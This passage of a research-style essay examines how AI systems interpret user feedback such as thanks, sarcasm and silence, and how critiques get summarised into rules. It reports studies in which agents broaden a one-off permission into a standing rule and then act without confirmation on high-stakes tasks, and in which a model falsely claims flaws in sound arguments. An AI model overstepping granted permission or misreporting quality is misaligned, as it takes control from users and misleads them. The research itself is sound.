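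First, 104 pairs of people played a game. In each of ten rounds, one player, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the other player, the teacher, could see the values, and afterwards the teacher sent the learner messages in ordinary words. Colour determined whether an object was good or bad, and shape determined by how much, so a learner who understood the messages could work out what to collect next.

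The researchers then wrote programs to take the learner's place. Each program splits a message into pieces, measures how positive or negative each piece is, and decides what it refers to. "Keep it up excellent" scores +17 and refers to the objects just collected. "I think Yellow is bad" scores −16 and refers to yellow. The program then estimates the teacher's values from

ζ = f · w + noise

where ζ is the sentiment, f lists the features that the message refers to, and w holds the value of each feature to the teacher. It starts with every value at zero and updates its estimates after each message.

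The literal reader uses only the sentiment in the words. If a teacher writes "pink circles", which expresses no sentiment, the reader has no reason to collect them. The pragmatic reader adds two assumptions adapted from the philosopher Paul Grice. The first is that speakers are brief, so the reader treats anything named without a verdict as recommended and sets ζ to +15. The second is that speakers mention what matters, so the reader lowers its estimate of every feature the teacher left out.

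In a live test with 148 new participants, the pragmatic reader earned 42.8% of the maximum score and the literal reader 34.7%. A small neural network trained on the earlier games earned 35.0%. Human learners had earned 44.3%, but they had also seen their scores, which the programs had not. When Sumers and colleagues tested the readers on descriptive messages alone, such as the one about yellow, the gap widened, with the pragmatic reader at 58.2% and the literal reader at 40.6%. The game is tiny and the sentiment tool crude by current standards, but both readers used the same tool and the same equation, so the difference comes from the pragmatic reader's added assumptions.

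Those assumptions don't hold in every setting. In the game, a teacher's silence about blue squares suggests that they aren't worth collecting. Scheurer's annotators had to address only the most important shortcoming of a summary, so their silence about its tone reveals very little about the tone.

#### When the theory is wrong

A wrong theory of the speaker can be worse than none. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied robots that infer a person's goal from what the person does. Let H₀ be a person who simply pursues the goal and H₁ one who acts so as to teach it. The literal robot R₀ assumes that it is watching H₀, and the pedagogic robot R₁ assumes H₁. If U is the payoff they share, then

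U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is by definition the best response to H₁. The second holds because H₁ does at least as well as H₀ when paired with R₀, and the third because R₀ is the best response to H₀. So a robot that looks for lessons in ordinary behaviour never does better than one that misses the lessons of a deliberate teacher.

With data from 60 people moving through a simple grid, the literal robot did slightly better even when people were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason may be that people vary. The model of a teacher fitted better than the literal model for only 70% of the people asked to teach.

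These results concern movements, so they don't overturn the finding about words. Sumers and colleagues had also tuned the strength of their assumptions to their game. Together, the two studies suggest that a theory of the speaker helps when it fits the people speaking, and that a developer has to test it on those people.

A language model acquires its assumptions about the speaker during training, and nobody has written them down. Instructions can change how it interprets the speaker's words. When Cao and colleagues prompted models to reason about the speaker's state of mind before answering, literal readings made up a smaller share of the errors. On the purpose-written questions, however, the errors shifted towards other wrong readings, so a model can avoid the literal meaning and still miss the intended one.

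### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Any interpreter will misread some critiques. How much this matters depends on whether the mistakes lean in one direction.

Suppose answer A is truly worth 0.60 and answer B 0.50. The interpreter scores critiques of both, and each reading has random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is large compared with the true gap of 0.10. The interpreter also adds 0.15 to B every time. Perhaps B ends with a friendly sentence, so more users say thanks, and the interpreter takes politeness for approval. The gap it measures will centre on

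0.60 − (0.50 + 0.15) = −0.05

so B looks better. With n independent readings of each answer, the standard error of the measured gap is √(0.5²/n + 0.5²/n). The chances below assume that the random errors follow a bell curve.

| Readings of each answer | Standard error of the gap | Chance that B wins, no systematic error | Chance that B wins, 0.15 added to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 44% | 53% |
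| 100 | 0.07 | 8% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | almost 0% | almost 100% |

More data corrects the ranking unless the systematic error is present. In that case, more data shrinks the standard error around the wrong ranking, and a developer who looks only at the standard error will become increasingly confident in it.

The size of the bias matters too. If the interpreter added 0.08 to B, the measured gap would average +0.02, and A would still come out ahead given enough readings. If it added 0.15 to both answers, the comparison wouldn't change. An auditor who wants to protect rankings should therefore look for errors that favour one kind of answer over another, and can worry less about errors that raise every score equally.

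An interpreter's error rate doesn't show which critiques it misreads. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on human comparisons after swapping 30% of the labels. One model reversed its preference on 23% of pairs when the swaps fell on the clearest comparisons and on 40% when they fell on the closest, nearly as many as when Wu swapped half of all labels at random (44%). An interpreter that is wrong 30% of the time could therefore be tolerable or ruinous, depending on which critiques it misreads.

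### Is there always something to be faithful to?

All of this assumes that a critique has a definite meaning. A user who replies "hmm, not quite" may not have decided what was wrong with the answer. If the interpreter reads this as "too long", it is hard to show that it is wrong, and an auditor who insists on "too formal" may also be inventing a meaning. Readers often disagree about such remarks. *CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026) reports very low agreement among trained annotators about the emotions behind indirect remarks, and attributes it to the remarks having several valid readings.

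But the speakers in those scenarios are fictional, so there was nobody to ask. A real critique has an author, who may know something that readers can't recover. For *iSarcasm* (2019), people labelled their own tweets as sarcastic or not, and outside annotators then tried to recover those labels. The annotators' F-score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect match, was only 0.616, even though the people who wrote the tweets knew which ones they meant sarcastically.

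More worryingly, a critique's author may not know either. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and explain each choice. On some trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. Wu concludes that asking people for their preferences partly constructs those preferences.

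People who write vague critiques can still rule out some readings. Someone who wrote "hmm, not quite" about a leaflet summary may not be able to choose between "too long" and "too formal", but will reject "I loved it" and "never summarise a leaflet again". An interpreter that returns either of the rejected readings is wrong under any theory of meaning. Where the writer can't choose, the faithful signal is as vague as the critique, such as a mild negative score with no hint. A precise hint would add content the writer never supplied, even if it improved the next answer.

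Wu's result limits how much an author's agreement proves. People who accept the opposite of their own choice might also accept a wrong reading of their own words, so agreeing with a reading is probably weaker evidence than rejecting it. The problem may be smaller when people care about the subject. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, participants noticed between a third and a half of the swaps when the topic was their own moral or political attitudes. Someone who needs a dose limit for their mother is likely to notice if an interpreter reads their complaint as praise.

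## Reading thanks, sarcasm and silence

Thanks, sarcasm and silence are easy to misread, because the words alone often don't show whether the answer was any good.

### Most replies contain no verdict

Only about 1% of user messages in WildChat contain praise, according to Jin and colleagues and two later studies, *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) and *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026). The studies differ much more on complaints. The two later ones classed 17% and 14.15% of messages as negative, well below the share that Jin and colleagues counted as retries with feedback. This gap suggests that complaints are hard to distinguish from new requests, but it doesn't measure error, because each study used a different language model to sort the messages, and their samples and definitions also differed.

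Small models have trouble recognising feedback in user messages. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, researchers labelled the user messages in 109 conversations as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither, and agreed with one another fairly well (a kappa of 0.74). GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, matched their labels 55.4% of the time and detected only 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback.

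An interpreter can ignore unclear messages. Peng and colleagues told their model to label a message "neutral ambiguity" unless it had strong evidence otherwise, and they left messages with that label out of training. Very few examples of approval remained, so they added two looser rules. A relevant follow-up question counted as approval, and so did a neutral message if the user had said something positive about the same topic within two turns. The second rule added about 12,310 positive examples, 29% more than before, although they had checked it on only 20 cases, 18 of which supported it.

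The rule slightly improved the resulting reward model on most parts of a standard benchmark, so it may be right on average, but individual readings are less certain. Naous and colleagues point out that a user who notices that an answer is incomplete may just refine the request without mentioning the fault. An interpreter can mistake that for interest in the topic.

### A small interpreter that can abstain

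Kongsilp's 127 nightly training runs show what can happen when an interpreter's readings determine what a policy learns. The policy, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters (1.7 billion in some runs), attempted 30 tasks a day, and a judge chose which attempts it trained on that night.

Most of the experiments took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The policy read a request, searched for a product and could buy one. A simulated user then reacted. Kongsilp measured progress by the average reward on 50 separate tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. The untrained policy scored about 13. When the judge was given the true outcome of each attempt, the score rose to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the policy judged its own attempts, the score reached 55 on day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14.

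The interpreter was a separate 0.6-billion-parameter model that stayed frozen throughout each run, so the policy's training could not change how it read people. It received the user's request, the type of move the user made next (such as replying, repeating the request or leaving) and the user's words. It never saw what the policy had done. It had five possible answers:

- 100: exactly right. The attempt becomes a lesson.
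- 80: acceptable. The attempt becomes a lesson with half the weight.
- 20: one part missed what the user asked for. The policy tries again, with a hint to change only that part.
- 0: wrong. The policy tries again from the start.
- Unclear: the policy learns nothing.

The scale had no middle score, so the interpreter had to choose approval or disapproval, or abstain. It also abstained whenever its confidence in an answer fell below a set threshold.

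#### Three versions

Kongsilp built three versions of the interpreter and trained the first mainly on the satisfaction labels that Peng and colleagues had produced for WildChat. Those labels covered few difficult cases, such as polite disappointment.

For version 2, a larger teacher model, Qwen3-32B, labelled reactions from six public datasets and 4,728 harder ones it had written itself, and the small interpreter learned to imitate its labels. Kongsilp then set the confidence threshold so that the interpreter misread as approval at most 3% of the reactions the teacher had labelled negative. When training left out one type of task at a time, this error rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.1% on the missing type, and was highest for booking and ordering, the type closest to shopping.

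Version 3 first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and gives a score only if it is. Sarcasm, silence, grudging acceptance and thanks for the effort are all supposed to fail this check.

| Reaction | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Perfect, exactly what I needed" | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| "Ok, that works" | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| "I guess that'll do" | 100 | Unclear | Unclear |
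| Warm thanks for trying, then leaves | 100 | Often approval | Unclear |
| Next request, without comment | 80 or unclear | Usually unclear | Unclear |
| "I said size 9" | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The version 1 entries are the interpreter's actual readings. The entries for later versions come mostly from their labelling guides, so they show what the interpreter was meant to do.

### What polite give-ups did to the policy

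Version 1 did reasonably well with a simulated user who either said one of a few fixed sentences or stayed silent. Four of its five runs scored between 34 and 59 on day 14, although none had learned from more than seven attempts.

Kongsilp then introduced a more realistic user. A program chose a behaviour that suited the outcome, such as praising, complaining or giving up, and another language model wrote the words. With this user, two runs of version 2 ended at 55 and 57, but three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered.

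That night, each of the three had learned from one, two or three cases in which the user politely gave up. In one case, a user wanted size 6.5 loafers for under $60, and the policy bought nothing. The user thanked it warmly for trying and left. Version 2 scored the reaction 100, with a confidence of 0.92.

A single lesson like this could do so much damage because almost all of the improvement in WebShop came from learning one very simple skill, finishing a purchase. The untrained policy bought something in 19% of the test tasks, and after two weeks with the true-outcome judge it did so in 99%. A thanked failure taught it to browse and leave without buying anything. Runs with an interpreter also had at most six lessons on the first night, so one bad lesson had a large effect. It might do less damage in a richer task.

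#### Waiting for a clear verdict

Version 3 avoided most of these misreadings. On reactions recorded in the earlier runs, it classified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success (6 of 589), compared with 15.8% for version 2 (93 of 589). However, it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59%, down from 70%.

This test was not independent, because Kongsilp designed version 3 after seeing version 2 fail, and version 3's labelling guide contains an example almost identical to one of the give-ups that had caused the trouble.

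In new runs, four of the five policies trained with version 3 scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 achieved with the true-outcome judge. The fifth collapsed to 0 after learning from one give-up on its first night, so even a 1% error rate left some risk.

The four good runs then faded, scoring between 9 and 22 by day 60. Bad lessons don't seem to explain this, since only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failures. The policies may have had too few lessons, about two a day compared with 20 or 21 under the true-outcome judge. But version 1's policies had learned from even fewer and kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp leaves the question open and suggests limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day to see whether its policy fades too.

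#### How much the bad lessons explain

Across 97 two-week runs with various judges, policies that learned from a larger share of failures ended with lower scores. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and ranges from −1 to 1, was −0.81. Without the runs that used the true outcome, it was −0.61.

Part of this correlation is circular, because a policy that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence because all the policies started at about the same level. Of the 20 main runs that used an interpreter, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. None of the other 13 collapsed, though one never learned anything and ended at 6.

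### Sarcasm and the limits of the teacher

The interpreter's teacher made similar mistakes. Under the guide for version 3, it read about half of the sarcastic reactions and about half of the politely unhappy ones as approval. It made the same mistake with a quarter of the grudging acceptances and 16% of the warm thanks for a failed attempt. Kongsilp concludes that using a bigger model doesn't by itself solve the problem.

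That conclusion may be too strong. The teacher wrote these reactions itself, as instructed. Without human readings of them, it is hard to know whether the teacher failed to recognise sarcasm or failed to write any. The best model in the irony tests by Cao and colleagues made few mistakes, so stronger models probably do have an advantage.

But even a strong model needs the right evidence. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025) gives the example of someone saying "Oh, that's just great" in a flat voice while rolling her eyes. A typed message lacks both of those cues, and the best remaining clue may be the answer the user is reacting to. For example, "Great summary" is sarcastic if the summary is three words long. Kongsilp's interpreter could not use this clue because it was never shown the policy's work.

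The answer was withheld because an interpreter that is given it may grade the answer instead of interpreting the user's reaction. Version 3 handles sarcasm by treating it as unclear. The policy then learns nothing from a sarcastic complaint, but at least it doesn't learn to repeat the mistake.

### Why a low error rate may not be enough

An interpreter with a 3% error rate sounds safe, but the quality of its lessons also depends on how often the policy succeeds. Let p be the share of attempts that succeed, a the share of successes that the interpreter accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts. The share of lessons that are sound is then

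a · p / (a · p + f · (1 − p))

On held-out reactions, version 3 accepted 44% of those that the teacher had labelled as approval, and its threshold kept false accepts at 3%. Suppose that it accepts real successes and failures at the same rates. This is generous, since many satisfied users say nothing. For every 10,000 attempts, the results would be:

| Attempts that succeed | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Lessons that are sound |
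|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,200 | 150 | 94% |
| 20% | 880 | 240 | 79% |
| 5% | 220 | 285 | 44% |

The interpreter is equally accurate in every row, but at a success rate of 5% there are 19 failures for every success, and accepting even 3% of those failures produces more bad lessons than good ones. Rates this low do occur, as when the untrained 0.6-billion-parameter policy solved 5% of the retail tasks in the customer-service benchmark that Kongsilp used.

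To keep 94% of lessons sound at that success rate, the interpreter could accept only about 0.16% of failures, or roughly three in 2,000. Kongsilp had 2,000 held-out reactions in total for setting the thresholds, which is too few to confirm such a low rate.

The formula also shows that abstaining raises the share of sound lessons only if it removes a larger fraction of the failures than of the successes. If a stricter threshold halves both a and f, the share stays the same and the policy has fewer lessons. Version 3 seems to have raised the share in WebShop, where misread give-ups and polite complaints fell by more than nine-tenths and recognised acceptances fell by about a sixth.

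### Sincere thanks for a failed task

Some false accepts aren't misreadings, because the user is sincerely thanking a model whose failure they can't see.

This happened often in τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark. The policy handled bookings and orders for a customer played by Gemini 3 Flash, and its success depended on a database the customer couldn't see. In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights. The policy didn't do so, but the customer thanked it and said that was all they needed. Version 3 scored the reaction 100, with a confidence of 0.99.

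That score was correct by the standard of fidelity because the customer had expressed clear approval. But 80% of the conversations that version 3 accepted during training were failures. Over 30 days, the larger policy's success rate fell from 23% to 4%.

The thanked failures may not account for the whole decline. The larger policy also got worse with the true outcome as judge, falling to 13%. With only three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% wasn't statistically significant. The smaller policy ended slightly higher with the interpreter (15%) than with the true outcome (13%).

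Reactions were more informative in some areas than in others. Before any training, version 3 found approval after 50% of successful retail conversations and 6% of failed ones. For airline tasks the pattern was reversed, with approval after 6% of successful conversations and 30% of failed ones. Refusing is the right outcome for some airline tasks, which may be why so few successful conversations there led to thanks.

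Some evidence suggests that real people also approve of failed tasks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in an earlier version of the benchmark. Participants rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check had marked as failures. They may have been unable to see the errors, but Zhou and colleagues blame the check, which requires an exact match with the expected database and can't detect a correct refusal. Both explanations could be true. The drop in buyers' ratings that Liang and colleagues measured is clearer evidence.

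Users can also be sincerely unhappy with a correct answer. Peng and colleagues found people complaining when a model had rightly refused a request. They used another model to identify such cases, which changed only about 572 labels in a dataset of some 186,000. With those changes, their smaller reward model preferred a justified refusal 90.4% of the time, up from 28.5%. But when a request was harmless, it preferred a helpful answer only 72.0% of the time, down from 97.0%.

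A user's reaction can't reflect what the user didn't know, however accurately the model interprets it, so Kongsilp recommends trusting a reaction only where the user could check the result. The person with the medicine leaflet can see whether the print is large, but can't tell that a dose limit is missing unless they also have the original leaflet or already know there should be one.

### Real users are blunter

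All of Kongsilp's users were simulated, and simulated users tend to be too polite. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the same customer-service tasks. Words such as "please" and "thank you" appeared in 39.2% of the simulated users' messages and 19.9% of the people's. Zhou and colleagues found a larger gap, with 49.0% of messages polite when GPT-4o played the customer and 15.3% when people did. Their participants also used more accusatory language than the simulated customers did.

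People may be even blunter in everyday use. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classifies the user's tone as blunt in 81.5% of 250,000 conversations and polite in 5.6%. "Blunt" here means terse commands that don't acknowledge the AI's answers.

Polite give-ups may therefore be less common in real life than in Kongsilp's experiments, but clear approval is also less common. The simulated shopper praised 40% of perfect purchases and plainly accepted another 20%, whereas only about 1% of real messages in WildChat contain praise. An interpreter that waits for a clear verdict would probably get even fewer lessons from real users. These studies don't measure whether thanks for failures are rarer than thanks for successes, so we can't tell from them whether those lessons would be cleaner.

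### Thanks and complaints in different languages

People also differ in when they say thanks. Floyd, Rossi and colleagues (2018), in *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude*, studied recordings of everyday life in eight languages and found that people expressed gratitude after only 5.5% of the 928 requests that others fulfilled for them. Usually they carried on with what they were doing. The rate was 14.5% in English and zero in Cha'palaa, a language of Ecuador that has no conventional way to say "thank you".

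These were conversations among family, friends and neighbours, and people may treat a machine differently. But if the habits carry over, an interpreter that learns only from expressed approval will extract more training signals from English speakers than from equally satisfied speakers of many other languages. The policy would then learn mostly from some of its users, even if the interpreter read every message correctly.

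Some polite remarks also aren't meant literally. In Persian *taarof*, a system of ritual courtesy, a taxi driver may tell a passenger to ride for free but expect the passenger to insist on paying. In *We Politely Insist* (2025), Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues gave five language models role-play scenarios of this kind. When *taarof* was expected, the models responded appropriately 34% to 42% of the time, compared with 81.8% for native speakers and 42.3% for people with no Iranian background.

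Prompting in Persian raised scores considerably, from 36.6% to 68.6% for DeepSeek V3. Some models had apparently learned more about the custom than their English responses showed, so translating critiques into English before interpreting them could be a mistake. However, the models date from 2024, and they were tested on taking part in conversations, not on interpreting critiques.

Speakers of the same language can also differ in how strongly they read the same words. In *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (Machino, Hofer and colleagues, 2025), British and American participants judged phrases such as "very helpful" and "quite difficult". The British participants took "very" as stronger than the Americans did, and "quite" as weaker, at least with negative words. So "The summary is quite boring" may be a milder complaint from a British user than from an American one.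 An interpreter that doesn't account for this would recognize the complaint but misjudge its strength.

Signs of sarcasm and dissatisfaction vary as well. According to *The Register Gap* (2026), Nigerian speakers can signal sarcasm by switching from Standard English to Pidgin, a cue that tests built from other kinds of English don't cover. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) cites a benchmark in which models trained on varieties such as British English did worse on others such as Indian English, especially at detecting sarcasm. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) describes a method that detected dissatisfied users best when it used each message together with the one before it. That advantage appeared in English but not in small samples of Polish, Spanish and Japanese.

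Models seem to read obvious signals well. In *T-FIX* (2025), experts agreed with a model's judgments about words like "please" and "thank you", but found it less reliable on indirect or culturally specific politeness. An interpreter may therefore have good average accuracy and still misread one group of users much more often than another. Simulated users are a poor way to detect this problem. Seshadri and colleagues found that, for participants aged 18 to 34, results with simulated users differed from those with real people by an average of 13.0 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English, and by 18.9 points for both speakers of African American English and participants from India. A threshold set with simulated users could easily be too loose for the people they represent worst.

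## Summarising critiques and merging them into rules

An interpreter can understand a critique and still change its meaning when writing it down. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent is doing a routine clean-up when a scripted user says, "go ahead, no need to check with me". The agent then writes a note for future sessions saying "do not ask for confirmation before taking actions". The note correctly reflects that the user wanted fewer questions, but it extends permission for one clean-up to every action the agent might take.

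Developers can hardly avoid shortening critiques, merging the ones that overlap and turning the result into rules, because a judge can't score answers against thousands of separate comments. If this rewriting tends to shift their meaning in one direction, collecting more critiques won't cancel out the shift.

### What models change when they reword text

Most experiments on rewording use essays, research findings or medical reports, not critiques of AI. But the models in them must change the words and keep the meaning, as an interpreter does, so the experiments show what kinds of error to look for. The error rates may be different for critiques.

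Models often make hedged statements sound more certain when they reword them. In one example from *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a radiology report gives lung disease as one possible explanation for an unusual empty space in the chest, and a model's paraphrase presents the disease as the cause. The researchers had five models reword 397 research findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, and another model judged which version of each text sounded more certain. When asked simply to paraphrase, the models changed the level of certainty in 24% to 64% of outputs, depending on the model and the type of text. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

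The judge's verdicts matched the consensus of 129 people better than the average person's did. But those people agreed only weakly with one another, so many of the changes may be slight or debatable.

An interpreter can turn a doubt into a correction by stating a critique with more certainty than the user did. Suppose a user writes, "I think the limit is ten tablets, but I may be wrong", when the limit in the leaflet is eight. If the interpreter passes on "The limit is ten tablets", a mistaken guess will enter training as fact.

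Models also alter conclusions. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked three models to revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, using an expert's written feedback on each essay. The essays date from 2021, before ChatGPT, so the researchers could compare the models' revisions with the students' own. The models made larger changes than the students did and tended to push the essays towards support for self-driving cars.

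Some conclusions changed even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student wrote that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". The grammar edit reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also removed "perhaps" and added a clause about waiting until the country could "truly reap their advantages".

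The researchers also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who had a model write much of the text than among people with no access to one. This is weaker evidence that models soften opinions, partly because GPT-4o judged which side each essay took. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how heavily to use the model, and those who relied on it most may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

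When models rewrote arguments in *CLEAR* (2025), the results were shorter and more negative in tone. An auditor therefore has to measure how a particular interpreter changes the tone of critiques, rather than assume that it makes them milder.

Summaries also tend to broaden claims. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for findings about particular people restated as claims about a whole category, past results restated in the present tense, and descriptions turned into recommendations. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect.

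Asking models for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with simply asking for a summary. In a separate comparison, those odds were nearly five times as high for GPT and DeepSeek models as for experts who summarised the same medical articles.

Newer models may do better, but interpreters face a particular difficulty here because part of their job is to turn descriptions into recommendations. For example, "This summary left out the dose limit" describes one answer, but training requires an instruction for future answers. "State the dose limit when summarising a medicine leaflet" is a fair reading of that critique, while "Always include every limit and warning" goes well beyond what the user said.

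### Merging many opinions and rewriting them repeatedly

A merged summary is shorter than the comments it replaces, so it has to leave some of them out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests 18 models on summarising people's opinions about public questions. For two of the questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions each and asked participants whether their view differed from most people's. The summaries represented these self-described minority views less well, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the tariffs question and by about 0.02 for the AI question. For groups formed at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

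These differences are small, and a trained model produced the scores, not the people who wrote the opinions. The model's ratings had a moderate correlation with human ratings, about 0.48, which was much higher than that of general-purpose judges. The gap reappeared when the researchers defined a minority view by how unusual its text was, which identified almost entirely different people. They suggest that people who described their own views as minority views were easier to overlook because they tended to write less confidently.

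Rare critiques may matter most. If 200 users call a leaflet summary too long and three notice that the dose limit is missing, merging their critiques by frequency will produce a critique that favours shorter summaries. Training on it could make the omission more common.

Errors can also build up when models repeatedly rewrite a text. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate texts from English into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle. After ten translations into Thai and back, a bus was being fined, and after fifty, the bus was receiving compensation. Stricter prompts and less random sampling reduced the drift.

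A feedback system is more likely to rewrite a critique two or three times than 100, but distortions can grow even over a few rewrites. In tests by Belem and colleagues, one Claude model had raised the certainty of 20% of medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For research findings, most of the change came with the first paraphrase. A sensible precaution would be to give every step the critic's original words, so that errors in one rewrite aren't passed on to the next.

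### When one remark becomes a standing rule

Liang and colleagues measured how much an agent's notes broaden what a user said. Five Claude models carried out low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, a scripted user objected, and the model later wrote a note about the user. A judge model rated the scope of each objection and each note on five levels, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. It rated 93.0% of 599 notes as broader than the objection, and the average difference was 2.05 levels.

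The instructions may have encouraged this, because they asked for a note that would help the user in future sessions. But the notes affected some models much more than the original conversations did. The researchers tested the models on 100 simulated everyday tasks with high stakes, in which the models should have checked with the user before acting. The table shows how often each model acted without checking.

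| Model | No memory | With the original conversation | With its own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 34% | 79% |
| Opus 4.7 | under 1% | 23% | 58% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

For three of the five models, the note was far more harmful than the conversation it came from, probably because the conversation makes clear how trivial the original chore was and the note often doesn't. Fable 5, the strongest of the five, was hardly affected, so stronger models may be less affected in general.

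Reading the notes would not have been enough to find the dangerous ones. Notes rated at the three narrowest levels still led to unchecked actions 79.1% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the broadest notes. A narrowly worded rule can therefore have a broad effect, because the model that follows it may apply it more widely than it was written. An auditor has to test how the policy behaves as well as compare the rule with the critique.

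Complaints about flattery can make a model overcorrect in the same way. In another experiment, scripted users described a setback, such as a failed exam, that followed feedback too gentle to catch their mistakes. When given notes from these conversations, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, compared with about 1% without notes.

#### Attempts to keep rules within their limits

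These agents only read their notes and aren't trained on them. C3PO, the method from *RLVF*, deals with the same problem in training. Given a piece of feedback, GPT-4 writes requests that the feedback applies to and similar requests that it doesn't. For example, feedback to answer Python coding questions with code alone applies to a request to write a queue in Python, but not to a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular. Training changes the model's answers to requests the feedback applies to and holds its other answers steady.

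With C3PO, behaviour outside the feedback's scope changed by an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.50 when the researchers just put the feedback in the prompt. But GPT-4 determines the limits of that scope, so if it misinterprets what the person giving feedback wanted, the error goes directly into the training data.

A simpler approach is to tell the model to be selective. In *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), models with access to stored preferences, such as a liking for jokes, wrote formal messages, for instance to a tax official. Human annotators had decided which preferences suited which messages, and a language model checked which ones appeared in each message. GPT-5.2 applied 40.95% of the unsuitable preferences, and Gemini 3 Pro applied 86.48%. Telling the models to leave out unsuitable preferences lowered these figures to 21.52% and 12.80%, and the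 models still used most of the suitable ones.

Asking another model to check a rule's scope is risky too. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on conversations in which an assistant had misused what it knew about a user. When the assistant had ignored a preference that applied, people recognised the error 94.4% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the best judge. Judges often noticed that something was wrong but mistook it for the opposite error, concluding that the assistant had followed a preference that didn't apply. A developer who acted on that verdict would narrow a rule that the assistant was already failing to apply.

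*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a correction into a rule stating the requested behaviour and its scope, conditions and exceptions. If the meaning remains unclear, the system keeps the rule inactive. On 19 coding tasks based on real users' corrections, six models followed 55.0% of the relevant preferences when they had a list of plain-language rules, and 70.1% when they had scoped rules and automatic checks during the work. The checks may explain much of the improvement. A separate language model call, not the user, confirms that each check preserves the rule's meaning, and the main experiments used simulated users.

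### CoVal: condensing 15,000 criteria

OpenAI's CoVal project shows what happens when models reword and merge real people's views. It is unusually easy to examine because OpenAI has published both the full set of criteria and the condensed set.

For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries. Each participant saw up to 20 invented requests to a chatbot on which people's values differ, such as whether universal basic income would help the American economy. For each request, they ranked four answers. They then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10, with negative numbers for things an answer should avoid, and could add their own criteria. Participants didn't see one another's additions, so each added criterion was rated only by the person who wrote it.

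The researchers condensed the results in several steps:

1. Language models removed unusable criteria, such as "+1" or "be neutral and take a position on one side". This left 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria, or about 15 per prompt. The researchers call this version CoVal-full.
2. A language model, with human review, reworded the criteria so that they all had positive ratings.
3. It merged criteria that overlapped and adjusted their ratings.
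4. It kept up to four criteria per prompt, choosing those with the highest average ratings that neither conflicted nor repeated one another. This version is CoVal-core.

Making every rating positive is harmless if each new criterion is the exact opposite of the old one. Let c be 1 when an answer meets the original criterion and 0 when it doesn't, and let w be the negative rating. Then

w · c = w + |w| · (1 − c)

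The original score and the reworded one, |w| · (1 − c), differ by w for every answer, so the ranking of the answers doesn't change. That no longer holds if the new wording asks for more or less than the exact opposite of the original.

Some of the original criteria are easy to misread. For example, "Do not mention Senegal, or mention another country" has a negative average rating, so an interpreter has to work out that people disliked answers that left Senegal out.

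#### Comparing the raw and condensed criteria

The published examples include a manager asking how to avoid hiring women without being sued, and someone asking about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some criteria are preserved well, but others change or disappear.

| Prompt | What participants rated | Condensed version | Change |
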